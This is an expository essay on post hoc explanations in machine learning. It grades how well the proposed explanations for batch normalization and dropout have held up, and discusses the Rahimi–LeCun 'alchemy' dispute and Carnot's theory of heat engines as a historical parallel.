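# Theories written after the fact in machine learning, and how often they have held up

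## What is a post hoc theory, and what would it mean for one to hold up?

In machine learning, a post hoc theory is an explanation, theorem or reinterpretation offered for a method already known to work. Such theories are very common because researchers usually find methods that work before they understand them. Even Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), who are optimistic about theory, write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that the methods for training neural networks still come largely from trial and error, and that theory plays little role in daily practice.

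It is easy to explain a success badly after the fact. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that several plausible explanations may fit the same behaviour of a network, and that researchers propose many of them post hoc, without specifying and checking them in advance. Where the explanations conflict, most of them must be wrong, even if the method works well.

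### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which can number from millions into the trillions. The function passes an input, such as a photograph or a stretch of text, through a series of layers to produce an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures the model's errors on data.

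For any setting of the weights one can compute the gradient, a list of slopes, one per weight, giving how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent moves every weight a little way against its slope:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ(t) stands for all the weights at step t, L for the loss and ∇L for its gradient. The learning rate, η, sets the size of each step. Training is slow if η is too small, and the steps overshoot if it is too large, which can make the loss rise.

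Calculating the gradient over all the data at every step usually takes too much computation, so practitioners use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which draws a random batch of examples at each step and moves downhill on the loss of that batch alone. The gradient differs slightly from batch to batch, which makes the path noisy. Full-batch training uses all the data at every step, so it doesn't have this noise. It is rare in practice but useful in experiments, because if a method keeps its advantage in full-batch training, coping with noise cannot be the whole reason for that advantage.

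A network can memorise its examples and still do badly on new ones, so researchers hold some data back. The training error is the network's error on the data it learned from, and the test error is its error on the held-back data. Some methods mainly make the training error fall faster, while others mainly lower the test error. An explanation of why a method speeds up training does not explain why it gives better results on new data.

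### Evidence, explanation and theorem

A paper that introduces a method typically reports experiments in which the method beat the alternatives, gives a reason for its success, and sometimes proves a theorem about it. Each of these parts can be wrong even if the others are right. The evidence that the method works comes from training the same network with and without it and comparing the results. That evidence would stand even if nobody knew why the method worked.

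In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) complain that papers often pass off speculation as explanation, and that readers take it as authoritative because it appears in a scientific paper. They include an example from their own work, in which Steinhardt wrote that high-dimensional data give an attacker more room to construct attacks, without running any experiment on the effect of dimension.

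Post hoc theories come in three kinds:

- A mechanism claim is a statement that a method works because it changes some named quantity. The inventors of batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network during training, said that it works by reducing "internal covariate shift", the change in a layer's inputs as earlier layers update.
- A guarantee is a theorem that a method will reach a stated result under stated assumptions. The authors of Adam, a popular variant of SGD, published a convergence proof along with it, in which other researchers later found an error.
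- A reinterpretation is a proof or argument that a method is equivalent, exactly or roughly, to something people already understand. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani argued that dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, amounts to approximate Bayesian inference, a standard way of reasoning under uncertainty.

Guarantees need particular care, because a theorem can be true and still fail as an explanation. A textbook result about gradient descent shows how. Suppose the loss is convex, meaning roughly bowl-shaped. Suppose also that its slope never exceeds G, and that the starting weights lie within a distance D of the best ones, θ*. Then after T steps at a suitable learning rate, the average of the weights along the way has a loss within DG/√T of the minimum. Quadrupling the number of steps halves that bound. The proof leans on an inequality that holds everywhere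 on a convex loss:

L(θ) − L(θ*) ≤ ∇L(θ) · (θ − θ*)

The inequality means that wherever the loss is above its minimum, a step against the gradient moves the weights at least partly towards the best setting. A neural network's loss is not convex. It can have many valleys, and the downhill direction may lead away from the deepest one. The inequality can then fail, and without it the bound does not follow. The theorem is still true, but it cannot explain why the network trains well.

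This is a common situation. Classical theory gives clean guarantees for simple convex models, but Simon and colleagues observe that neural networks perform better than that theory can guarantee or explain. Nguyen sees more value in such results, and credits convergence proofs in simple settings with motivating the use of the same algorithms on harder problems. That seems fair, but giving a good reason to try an algorithm falls well short of explaining why it worked.

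### Five grades

An explanation can meet one of five fates:

- Confirmed: it passed tests that it could have failed, in conditions like those in which people use the method.
- Narrowed: it holds, but in fewer settings, or for a smaller part of the benefit, than its authors first claimed.
- Displaced: no test contradicts it outright, but another explanation accounts for more of the evidence and researchers have largely moved to that one.
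- Refuted: a measurement, a counterexample or an error in the proof shows that the claim, as its authors stated it, is wrong.
- Too vague to test: nobody has specified an observation that would count against it.

These grades apply to explanations, not to methods. A guarantee may need two grades, one for the theorem and one for the claim that the theorem explains why the method works in practice. Whether a claim counts as narrowed or refuted often depends on how strongly one reads the original wording, and calling a claim "displaced" requires a judgement about what researchers now believe.

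The grades also don't measure usefulness. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) note that two explanations can be equally accurate while only one helps anyone build a better model. They want researchers to spend less effort on narrow hypotheses that fit a single odd phenomenon and more on broad theories that apply in other settings.

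### Testing a mechanism claim

Take an invented case. A method, M, lowers the test error, and its inventor says that it does so by keeping the weights small.

The first step is to measure the weights with and without M. If M does not shrink them, the claim is false. Even if it does, that is only weak support for the claim, because a method that alters training also changes many other quantities, and any of these could be responsible. The measurement itself is easy. Simon and colleagues stress that researchers can record every weight, gradient and loss value in a network, and they attribute the difficulty to the complexity of training, since none of it is hidden.

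A more demanding test is to change the quantity while keeping the method. Researchers can keep M but add something that pushes the weights back up to the size they would have had without M. If the network does just as well, small weights were not necessary for the improvement. Researchers can also shrink the weights some other way in a network that does not use M. If the improvement then appears, small weights are sufficient for it, at least in that network.

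Biologists reason about brain circuits and genes in much the same way. According to *Advancements in the Quest to Map, Monitor, and Manipulate Neural Circuitry*, monitoring a circuit yields only correlations, inhibiting it shows whether it is necessary for a behaviour, and activating it shows whether it is sufficient. *The Epistemic Value of Gain of Function Experiments* recommends combining the two kinds of manipulation because each has a weakness. When removing a gene abolishes a function, a hidden variable may still be the cause. Adding a gene can show that it causes a new property, but perhaps only in the experiment's artificial setting.

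Both worries also apply to M. Raising the weights again might do unrelated damage, in which case a loss of performance would prove little. And if M helps in two ways, blocking one might make no visible difference even though it mattered.

The remaining test is to predict a result nobody has seen yet. If small weights are the reason M helps, M should do little for a network whose weights stay small anyway. An inventor who writes this down before running the experiment risks being wrong. Philosophers use the term predictivism for the view that evidence confirms a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when the theory was made to fit a result already known. *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the continuing debate over whether and why this is so.

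Whatever philosophers decide, machine learning has a practical reason to care whether a hypothesis came before or after the result. A hypothesis built around a known result cannot fail on that result. Psychologists call this practice HARKing, for "hypothesizing after the results are known". *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) describes the machine-learning version as trying various ideas against a benchmark and publishing only the most promising. Jeffares and van der Schaar suggest borrowing preregistration from the natural sciences, where researchers put the hypothesis on record before the experiment. That would change how the field works, since by Nguyen's account successful results in AI typically come from open-ended experimenting and seldom from confirming a prediction.

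### The alchemy dispute

These questions caused a public quarrel in December 2017. Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, said that machine learning had become alchemy while accepting a "Test of Time" award with Ben Recht at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The comparison was only partly an insult. Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* recounts that alchemists discovered metallurgy, glass-making and various medicines, but also believed they could turn base metals into gold. Rahimi's charge, as Hutson's *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?* summarizes it, was that researchers do not know why some algorithms work and others don't. He did not want systems that govern healthcare and mediate public debate to be built on alchemy.

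Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was directing AI research at Facebook at the time, replied the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He called the comparison insulting and wrong, and argued that the telescope came before the theory of optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics and the airplane before aerodynamics. In his view, this happens because theorists are drawn to simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only once it has practical importance. LeCun also thought the demand for theory had done harm. He wrote that the field dropped neural networks for over ten years because they had no guarantee of convergence, despite ample evidence that they worked. He compared the switch to methods with proofs to looking for lost car keys under the street light.

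Rahimi replied within hours, and more softly. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, he wrote that the problem was pedagogy, not theory, and that "math for math's sake" would not help. He said newcomers see models that work as a whole but cannot tell what each part does. He wanted "simple experiments, simple theorems" that would let people share insights in small pieces.

By then their positions were close. Rahimi granted that alchemical approaches are important because they speed the field up and fix immediate problems. LeCun granted that the field needs a better understanding of its methods. He went further in the abstract of a talk in the programme for the Institute for Advanced Study's *Deep Learning* (2019), calling empiricism legitimate but "inefficient". They still disagreed about whether there are simple theorems to find. LeCun suspected that there may be none specific to neural networks, much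 as there is no general formula for the motion of three bodies under gravity. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* sided with Rahimi on this point, arguing that someone who wants to understand the terrain, and not just to get the keys back, does well to start where the light is good. In any case, every test of a mechanism claim can be done with simple experiments, without a theorem.

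LeCun's argument is a good defence of using methods that nobody can yet explain. It does not show whether the first explanations of those methods are true, so a reader can accept all of the history and still doubt a given paper's explanation of its results. Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge* (2021) presents the same history sympathetically and adds that people built ships for millennia before anyone had equations for fluid motion. It also notes that alchemy "overpromised and underdelivered".

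Steam engines were already draining mines and forging iron when the French engineer Sadi Carnot set out to explain them. At that time, according to APS's *June 12, 1824* (2009), Carnot and his peers thought heat was a weightless, invisible fluid. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, a machine ethicist, rejected the comparison with steam engines, telling VentureBeat that such engineering grew out of natural science, so its builders understood the underlying mechanisms. That may be true of dams, which are Gilbert's example, but it is not true of steam engines.

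Carnot's theory, published in 1824, is therefore a post hoc theory in the full sense. Carnot compared an engine to a waterfall. He thought that heat does work as it falls from a hot body to a cold one, and that all of it reaches the cold body. He concluded that the ratio of work to heat depends only on the two temperatures, and not on whether the engine runs on steam, air or anything else.

The picture was wrong because an engine uses up some of the heat as it does work. This follows from the conservation of energy, which Mayer and Joule established in the 1840s. *Reflections of Sadi Carnot* (de Oliveira, 2025) describes how Rudolf Clausius, in work published from 1850 onwards, dropped the claim that all the heat comes through but kept the principle about temperatures, which he used to define entropy and state the second law of thermodynamics. The principle could survive because Carnot's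 proof that no engine can beat a certain limit does not depend on the false assumption, as *Sadi Carnot, 'Founder of the Second Law of Thermodynamics'* (Erlichson, 1999) argues. On either view of heat, a better engine could drive an ordinary one in reverse and have work left over for nothing. The engines kept running during the quarter of a century or so that it took to separate the sound principle from the false mechanism.

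## Did batch normalization work for the reason its inventors gave?

Batch normalization rescales the signals inside a neural network so that each one has a mean of zero and a variance of one across every training batch. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google introduced it in 2015, and within three years most deep networks used it by default. Researchers agree that it speeds up training, but they have offered at least four explanations for why.

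### The method and the original explanation

A layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and passes each of the resulting numbers through a simple nonlinear function. Batch normalization acts between these two operations. Take one unit of the layer, and let x₁, …, xₘ be the numbers it produces for the m examples in a batch. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, compute the mean μ and variance σ² of these numbers and replace each xᵢ with yᵢ:

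x̂ᵢ = (xᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

yᵢ = γx̂ᵢ + β

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The network learns γ and β along with its weights, so it can undo the normalization wherever that lowers the loss. After training, fixed values replace the batch mean and variance, so the output for one photograph does not depend on which others are in the batch.

Ioffe and Szegedy, who invented batch normalization, argued that it reduces internal covariate shift, the drift in each layer's inputs during training that forces the layer to keep adapting. They thought this drift was especially harmful in networks that use the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that is almost flat for large inputs. If the drift pushes a unit onto the flat part, its gradient nearly vanishes and learning stalls. They expected that fixing the mean and variance of each layer's inputs would keep the inputs steadier and speed up training.

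Their evidence for the method was strong. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, their unnormalized network took 31 million steps to reach 72.2% accuracy. Adding only batch normalization cut this to 13.3 million. A normalized version with five times the learning rate and several other changes needed 2.1 million. The same increase in learning rate made the unnormalized network's weights diverge.

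The evidence for the explanation was much thinner. Ioffe and Szegedy trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and plotted the inputs to one typical unit, which drifted less during training with batch normalization. They also showed that batch normalization made a deep sigmoid network trainable, and took this as verification that reducing the shift helps. But the method changes many other things too, and they never varied the shift while keeping the method in place.

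Ioffe and Szegedy said they arrived at the method by trying to reduce the shift. Their explanation may therefore have come before their results, which would make it less post hoc than many in this field, but it was no better tested. Others soon built on it. The 2016 paper *Normalization Propagation*, for example, credited them with identifying an important problem and proposed another way to remove the shift.

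### Putting the shift back

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues ran the missing experiment in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018). They noted how poorly researchers understood the method, citing Rahimi and Recht's 2017 talk, which had started the alchemy dispute.

They trained VGG, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. The network learned faster with batch normalization and reached a test accuracy of 83%, against 80% without it. But the distributions of inputs to its layers were only marginally more stable during training with batch normalization than without it.

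Next they added random noise after each normalization. The noise had a non-zero mean, and they redrew its distribution at every step, so the next layer's inputs were even less stable than in the unnormalized network. If batch normalization works by keeping these inputs stable, the noise should have eliminated its advantage. Instead, the noisy network trained almost as well as the ordinary normalized one, and much better than the network without normalization. The same amount of noise stopped the unnormalized network from training at all.

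A defender of the original idea could reply that random noise is not the shift that Ioffe and Szegedy had in mind, which comes from updates to earlier layers. Santurkar and colleagues therefore also defined the shift by its effect on the gradient. For a given layer and batch, let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's weights. Let G′ be the same gradient recalculated after all the earlier layers have taken their training step. The shift is the size of the difference:

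shift = ‖G − G′‖

A large value means that updates to the earlier layers have made the layer's planned step out of date. On this measure, networks with batch normalization often had more shift than those without.

The most striking case was a 25-layer network with no nonlinear functions, trained on synthetic data using the full batch at every step, which ruled out nonlinearity and sampling noise as complications. Without batch normalization, the network had almost no shift at any point. With it, G and G′ were almost uncorrelated, yet the network performed much better.

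Some researchers have since defended the original idea. Huang and Yu (2020), in *An Internal Covariate Shift Bounding Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks*, note that batch normalization controls only the mean and variance, so the rest of the distribution can still drift. They propose a different measure of the shift and a method to limit it. But they also say it is unknown whether batch normalization reduces the shift, so their paper doesn't support the 2015 claim. Awais and colleagues defended that claim more directly the same year, arguing that a network can have the properties named in rival explanations without benefiting from them. This is a reason to doubt those explanations, but it doesn't explain why the noisy networks trained so well.

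Santurkar and colleagues refuted the explanation on both definitions they tested, though it still appears in recent texts such as *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026). Someone could always propose a third definition, but repeatedly changing the definition to defend the explanation would make it too vague to test. In *Understanding Batch Normalization*, Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues (2018) complained that the concept is so loosely defined that it is hard to falsify.

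### A smoother loss landscape

Santurkar and colleagues argued instead that batch normalization makes the loss landscape smoother, meaning that the loss and its slope both change more gradually as the weights change. The gradient gives the slope only at the starting point of a step, so a longer step is safe if the slope changes little along the way.

"How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?" (2018) tested whether batch normalization makes the loss landscape smoother. At various points in training, it measured how much the gradient changed as the weights moved along the gradient direction. The gradient changed far less in a VGG network with batch normalization than in one without it, by a factor of nearly 100 early in training.

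They also proved a theorem about inserting one batch normalization layer into a network while leaving all the weights as they are. Let g be the gradient of the original loss with respect to one unit's outputs x₁, …, xₘ, and let ĝ be the corresponding gradient after the insertion. Then

‖ĝ‖² ≤ (γ²/σ²) · [ ‖g‖² − (1/m)(Σgᵢ)² − (1/m)(g · x̂)² ]

Normalization removes the effect of adding the same amount to all the outputs or multiplying them all by the same factor. The loss therefore no longer changes in those two directions, and the two subtracted terms remove the gradient's components along them. The factor in front shrinks the gradient further if σ is larger than γ, and Santurkar and colleagues report that σ tends to be large in practice.

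The theorem compares two networks with the same weights, at one layer and one moment, with γ and β held constant. In real training, the two networks would follow different paths and soon have very different weights. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether the normalized network's path is smoother, and answering that question requires some background on how gradient descent becomes unstable.

### The edge of stability

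In full-batch gradient descent on a parabola with curvature a, each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηa, where η is the learning rate. If η is 0.1 and the curvature is 15, the factor is −0.5, so each step overshoots the minimum but halves the distance to it. If the curvature is 25, the factor is −1.5, and each overshoot is bigger than the last. The overshoots grow whenever the curvature is above 2/η, which here is 20.

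A network's loss curves by different amounts in different directions. The largest curvature is called the sharpness, and it equals the top eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. If the loss were quadratic, training would diverge whenever the sharpness exceeded 2/η, where η is the learning rate.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that full-batch training goes past this limit as a matter of course. It typically happens as follows:

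1. While the sharpness is below 2/η, it tends to keep rising. Cohen and colleagues call this progressive sharpening and say they do not know why it occurs.
2. Once the sharpness passes 2/η, the weights start to swing back and forth along the most sharply curved direction, and the swings grow, just as on the parabola.
3. The swings become large enough to make the loss jump.
4. On a parabola the weights would now fly off to infinity. In a network, the sharpness stops rising and hovers at or just above 2/η. The loss goes up and down from step to step but continues to fall over longer periods.

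Cohen and colleagues named this last regime the edge of stability. When they lowered the learning rate partway through a run, the sharpness began to climb again until it reached the new, higher limit, so the learning rate had evidently been holding it down. A later theory, central flows, describes the average path of the weights in this regime.

Tiny steps can keep training below the limit, but they make it extremely slow. Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG with batch normalization on CIFAR-10 using steps too small to cause instability, and the sharpness rose from about 6 to 2,227.6. For training to remain stable throughout, the learning rate would have to be below 2/2,227.6, or about 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps. At a learning rate of 0.16, the same network finished in 329 steps, about 50 times faster.

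This is awkward for a large body of theory. Many convergence proofs assume that the curvature never exceeds some bound S, because then a single step satisfies

L(θ − η∇L(θ)) ≤ L(θ) − η(1 − ηS/2) ‖∇L(θ)‖²

The inequality guarantees a decrease in the loss only if S is less than 2/η. At the edge of stability, the sharpness is at least that high, so the bracketed term is zero or negative and the guarantee no longer holds. The loss rises on many steps. The proofs are correct, but on these networks they apply only to learning rates smaller than anyone would use in practice.

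### How much of the smoothness account is left

Cohen and colleagues then compared small convolutional networks with and without batch normalization, training both on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at the same learning rates. In both, the sharpness rose to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate. At very small learning rates, the normalized network's sharpness reached this limit at points between steps, although it had at first seemed to stay below it. So in full-batch training, batch normalization does not reduce the sharpness along the path the weights take.

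Santurkar and colleagues had used a slightly different measure, "effective smoothness", which is the largest change in the gradient per unit of distance along the direction of the step. Despite the name, a higher value means a less smooth landscape. Cohen and colleagues also measured effective smoothness, and it too jumped to 2/η in both networks.

Cohen and colleagues reconcile the two papers in an appendix. The earlier VGG experiment used a learning rate of 0.1, and the effective smoothness hovered around 20, or 2 divided by the learning rate, both with and without batch normalization. The values fluctuated less in the normalized network, but Cohen and colleagues reject the interpretation that its effective smoothness was better. The earlier experiment on linear networks showed a large difference, but Santurkar and colleagues had measured it over a distance 30 times the length of a training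 step. When Cohen and colleagues used the actual step length, the difference disappeared.

They concede that the long-distance measurement may explain why normalized networks can train with larger steps. That seems sensible, because the shape of the landscape 30 steps away matters a lot to someone who wants to raise the learning rate thirtyfold, even though it has no effect on a network taking single steps.

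Strictly speaking, Cohen and colleagues' findings apply only to full-batch training. Under SGD, the sharpness doesn't settle at a predictable value, and smaller batches tend to keep it lower. Still, the VGG measurements came from SGD and also sat near 2/η, which is suggestive.

I would be wrong to call the smoothness account refuted outright, since its theorem stands and the landscape does look smoother over long distances.

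The smoothness explanation deserves the grade "narrowed" because batch normalization makes larger steps possible, but a smoother path does not explain its advantage at a given step size. In the comparison by Cohen and colleagues, the normalized network trained faster than the unnormalized one at every learning rate, even though the sharpness was the same. *Re-Thinking the Effectiveness of Batch Normalization and Beyond* (Peng, Yu and Yu, 2024) also questions whether smoothness is enough to explain the method's success.

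### Larger learning rates

Bjorck and colleagues argued that batch normalization helps mainly by allowing higher learning rates. They trained a 110-layer ResNet, a type of network in which each block adds its output to its input, on CIFAR-10. With batch normalization, the network trained at a learning rate of 0.1 in 165 passes through the data. Without it, they had to cut the learning rate to 0.0001, and training took roughly 2,400 passes and ended at a lower accuracy.

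They then trained the normalized network at the same learning rate, 0.0001, and its test accuracy was no better than that of the unnormalized network. At 0.003, the result fell in between. In this network, batch normalization improved accuracy only when the learning rate was too high for the unnormalized network to train successfully.

To find out why the unnormalized network failed at high learning rates, they examined the individual steps at which training broke down. The signals grew from layer to layer until the output exploded. Batch normalization prevents this by resetting the scale of the signals at each layer on every step. If that is the reason it helps, resetting less often should do harm, and high learning rates did stop working when they updated the mean and variance only on every other batch. Shallower networks should also train better without normalization, since the signals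 have fewer layers in which to grow. A 32-layer ResNet without it did train at a learning rate of 0.1.

Another experiment used a single normalization layer, placed after the last block. This network could train at learning rates up to 0.03 and reached a test accuracy of 90.1%, achieving about two-thirds of the improvement that full batch normalization brings. The result also counts against the original explanation, because the inputs to nearly all the layers were free to drift.

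Much of the trouble seems to come from the random initial weights. After one pass through the training data at a learning rate of 0.0001, the unnormalized 110-layer network could continue at 0.01, which is 100 times higher. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) mentions several works in which researchers removed batch normalization and got similar results by changing the initial weights or scaling the output of each block.

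Bjorck and colleagues also explain why a larger learning rate should improve accuracy on new data. It makes each SGD step noisier, and they argue that the noise steers training away from sharp minima, which often generalize poorly. This part of their explanation is weaker because they relied on other researchers' findings about sharp minima and did not test it separately.

Higher learning rates can't explain all of batch normalization's benefit. Cohen and colleagues saw faster training with it even at equal learning rates, as Ioffe and Szegedy had in 2015. Of Ioffe and Szegedy's nearly 15-fold speed-up, a factor of about 2.3 came from adding batch normalization with the initial learning rate unchanged. The remaining factor of 6.3 came from the higher learning rate and the other changes together. The learning-rate explanation has passed several tests that it could have failed, and it can be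 called confirmed for very deep ResNets, but it has been narrowed as a general explanation of the method's benefits.

### What happens when the weights double

Batch normalization is also scale invariant, which helps explain why large steps do so little damage. If a unit produces the numbers 1, 3 and 5 for a batch of three examples, their mean is 3 and their standard deviation is about 1.63, so the normalized values are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If the unit's weights are doubled, the numbers become 2, 6 and 10, with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of about 3.27, and the normalized values stay the same. The later layers therefore receive the same numbers, and the loss doesn't change.

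The gradient, however, is halved. Writing W for the weights and a for any positive factor, scale invariance means that L(aW) = L(W). Differentiating both sides with respect to W gives

∇L(aW) = (1/a) ∇L(W)

When the weights double, each step becomes half as long, so it changes the weights by a quarter as much in relative terms. The effective learning rate is therefore η/‖W‖², which falls as the weights grow.

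Large steps also make the weights grow. Because rescaling W leaves the loss unchanged, the gradient is always at right angles to W, and Pythagoras' theorem gives the length after a step of plain gradient descent:

‖W_new‖² = ‖W‖² + η²‖∇L(W)‖²

Suppose the weights and the gradient both have length 1 and the learning rate is 3, which is far too high. After one step, the squared length of the weights is 10, and the effective learning rate has dropped from 3 to 0.3. A step that is much too large therefore makes the following steps smaller. Without normalization, larger weights tend to increase the gradient, which makes the following steps even larger.

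Ioffe and Szegedy gave the identity for the gradient in their original paper, a few pages after the explanation that became famous. They concluded that batch normalization makes training less sensitive to the size of the weights and would stabilize the weights' growth. The first claim holds because the identity is exact apart from the small constant ε. The second also follows from the identity, at least for plain gradient descent, because larger weights have smaller gradients, so each step adds less to their length.

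Scale invariance does not account for everything that batch normalization does. The ResNet with a single normalization layer kept two-thirds of the gain, even though the weights of its inner blocks are not scale-invariant on their own, since doubling one block's weights would change how much that block contributes to the total. Practitioners also commonly use weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. Researchers are still studying how this shrinkage combines with the weights' growth, as in *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?* (2026).

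### Doing without normalization

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, mostly use methods related to batch normalization. The most common is layer normalization, which calculates the mean and variance of each example's features separately and so doesn't depend on the batch. In *Transformers without Normalization*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) plotted the outputs of trained layer normalization layers against their inputs and found S-shaped curves. About 99% of the values lay on the nearly straight middle part, and the layers squashed the extreme ones.

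They guessed that this squashing is what makes normalization important, and tested the idea by replacing each normalization layer with a function that squashes large values but calculates no mean or variance:

DyT(x) = γ tanh(αx) + β

The network learns α, γ and β. An image Transformer scored 82.5% on ImageNet with this function and 82.3% with layer normalization. In language models with 7 billion to 70 billion weights, the final training loss was within 0.01 of the normalized versions' loss. So squashing is a sufficient substitute for normalization, at least in these networks. They don't require a fixed mean and variance, or exact scale invariance, which this function lacks because doubling x changes its output.

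*Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) introduces a related function that outperforms layer normalization on images, speech and DNA sequences. These experiments don't settle why batch normalization works, because they replaced other forms of normalization. Here too, a theory came after the method. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives a similar function that resembles normalization more closely than tanh does in how it treats outliers.

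*The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (Than, 2025) revives the smoothness account in a more ambitious form. Than proves that if the signals entering the normalization layers vary widely, each of these layers reduces the network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change as the input changes. The total reduction is exponential in the number of normalization layers. Than derives from this that normalization makes the loss smoother, speeds up training and improves results on new data.

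The proofs cover deep networks, which is an advance on earlier theorems about one layer or very simple models. But the theory has the same difficulty as its predecessor in explaining faster training. A better bound on the landscape as a whole does not show that the path training takes is smoother, and in full-batch training the sharpness rises to about 2/η with or without normalization. An advantage that compounds with every layer is also hard to reconcile with the finding that one layer supplies two-thirds of it. Other theorists still work on much simpler cases. *A Mechanism Study of Delayed Loss Spikes in Batch-Normalized Linear Models* (2026), for example, concerns networks without nonlinear functions.

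## What became of the explanations of dropout?

Dropout switches off a random part of a neural network at every training step. Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto introduced it in 2012 to reduce overfitting, in which a network learns accidental features of its training examples and then does badly on new ones. The group gave two explanations of why dropout worked, and other researchers soon added more. One of these, a Bayesian reinterpretation, led people to use the randomness in a network's answers as a measure of how uncertain those answers were.

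### The method and its inventors' explanations

In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) dropped each hidden unit with probability one half every time they presented a training example. Hidden units lie between the input and the output, and a dropped unit outputs zero for that step. After training, they kept all the units on and halved their outgoing weights, because twice as many units were active as during training, on average.

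Dropout clearly worked. On ImageNet, using it in a single layer cut the error rate from 48.6% to 42.4%. The group's longer paper, *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014), reports improvements on images, speech, text and genetic data.

The main original explanation of dropout was that it prevents "co-adaptation". In an ordinary network, a unit may be useful only because certain other units correct its mistakes. That arrangement can fit the training data but fail on new data. If each of those other units is missing half the time during training, the unit has to learn something useful by itself. The "Motivation" section of the 2014 paper compares this to sexual reproduction, which breaks up sets of genes that work well only together.

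They also described dropout as a way to average many networks with little computation. Such averaging usually reduces errors. A network with n units has 2ⁿ "thinned" versions, one for each choice of units to keep. Dropout trains a randomly chosen version at each step, and all the versions share weights. After training, the full network with its weights halved approximates their average.

The evidence for the co-adaptation explanation was pictures of what the units had learned. The units of a digit-recognition network responded to simple strokes when trained with dropout, but their patterns were hard to interpret when trained without it. Hinton and colleagues took this as confirmation. Srivastava and colleagues repeated the comparison with autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, and concluded that breaking up co-adaptations is "probably the main reason" for dropout's lower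 errors. But their two autoencoders reproduced new images about equally well, even though dropout had changed the features, so the pictures do not show that the change in features causes the lower errors.

### Does dropout work by averaging?

The averaging account was easier to test. Warde-Farley, Goodfellow and colleagues (2013), in *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks*, trained networks with only 20 hidden units, which have 2²⁰, or about a million, thinned versions. They ran every version and averaged the predictions. On all seven tasks, scaling down the weights instead gave error rates that did not differ significantly from those of the exact average.

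So the full network does approximate an average. To find out whether averaging explains the benefit, they trained 360 networks on handwritten digits, each with its own weights and its own fixed set of missing units. Their combined prediction had an error rate of 1.66%, compared with 1.06% for a single network trained with dropout.

The comparison is not quite fair, since 360 is tiny next to the number of thinned networks in dropout, and Warde-Farley and colleagues had tuned the training settings for dropout. Still, it suggests that much of the benefit comes from the thinned networks sharing weights, which ordinary averaging does not involve.

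Removing units may not be necessary. Srivastava and colleagues multiplied each unit's output by a random number drawn from a bell curve centred on 1, so units almost never disappeared completely. The error rate with this method was 0.95% on digits, compared with 1.08% for ordinary dropout, and 12.5% on the small images of CIFAR-10, compared with 12.6%. The averaging account correctly describes what the final network computes, but it therefore explains only part of why that network does well.

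### An exact result for linear regression

Linear regression predicts a number y from features x₁, …, x_d by a weighted sum, w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. Suppose dropout keeps each feature with probability p and divides the kept ones by p, so that their average size stays the same. The prediction becomes

ŷ = Σⱼ wⱼ rⱼ xⱼ / p

where each rⱼ is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The mean of ŷ is the ordinary prediction. Since rⱼ has variance p(1 − p), the variance of ŷ is

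Var(ŷ) = ((1 − p)/p) Σⱼ wⱼ² xⱼ²

The average squared error of a random prediction equals the squared error of its mean plus its variance. Adding this up over all the training examples, numbered by i, gives the average loss under dropout:

Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σⱼ wⱼ xᵢⱼ)² + ((1 − p)/p) Σⱼ wⱼ² Σᵢ xᵢⱼ²

Dropout has the same effect, on average, as adding a penalty for large weights. Statisticians have long used a similar penalty, in ridge regression, to reduce overfitting. With dropout, the penalty on each weight also depends on how large the feature it multiplies tends to be.

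Take one example with features 2 and 1, weights 1 and 3, and a target of 6. The ordinary prediction is 5, so the squared error is 1. With p = ½, there are four equally likely cases:

| Features kept | Prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 10 | 16 |
| First only | 4 | 4 |
| Second only | 6 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 36 |

The average squared error is 14. The formula also gives 14, adding the ordinary error of 1 to a penalty of 1² × 2² + 3² × 1² = 13.

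In this setting, the explanations are compatible. The four predictions average 5, the ordinary prediction, so the full model is the average of the thinned ones. The penalty also discourages weights that depend heavily on each other. If two features both equal 1 and the target is 2, the weights (1, 1), (2, 0) and (3, −1) all predict it exactly, but at p = ½ their penalties are 2, 4 and 10. The last pair has the largest penalty because one weight has to cancel the excess of the other.

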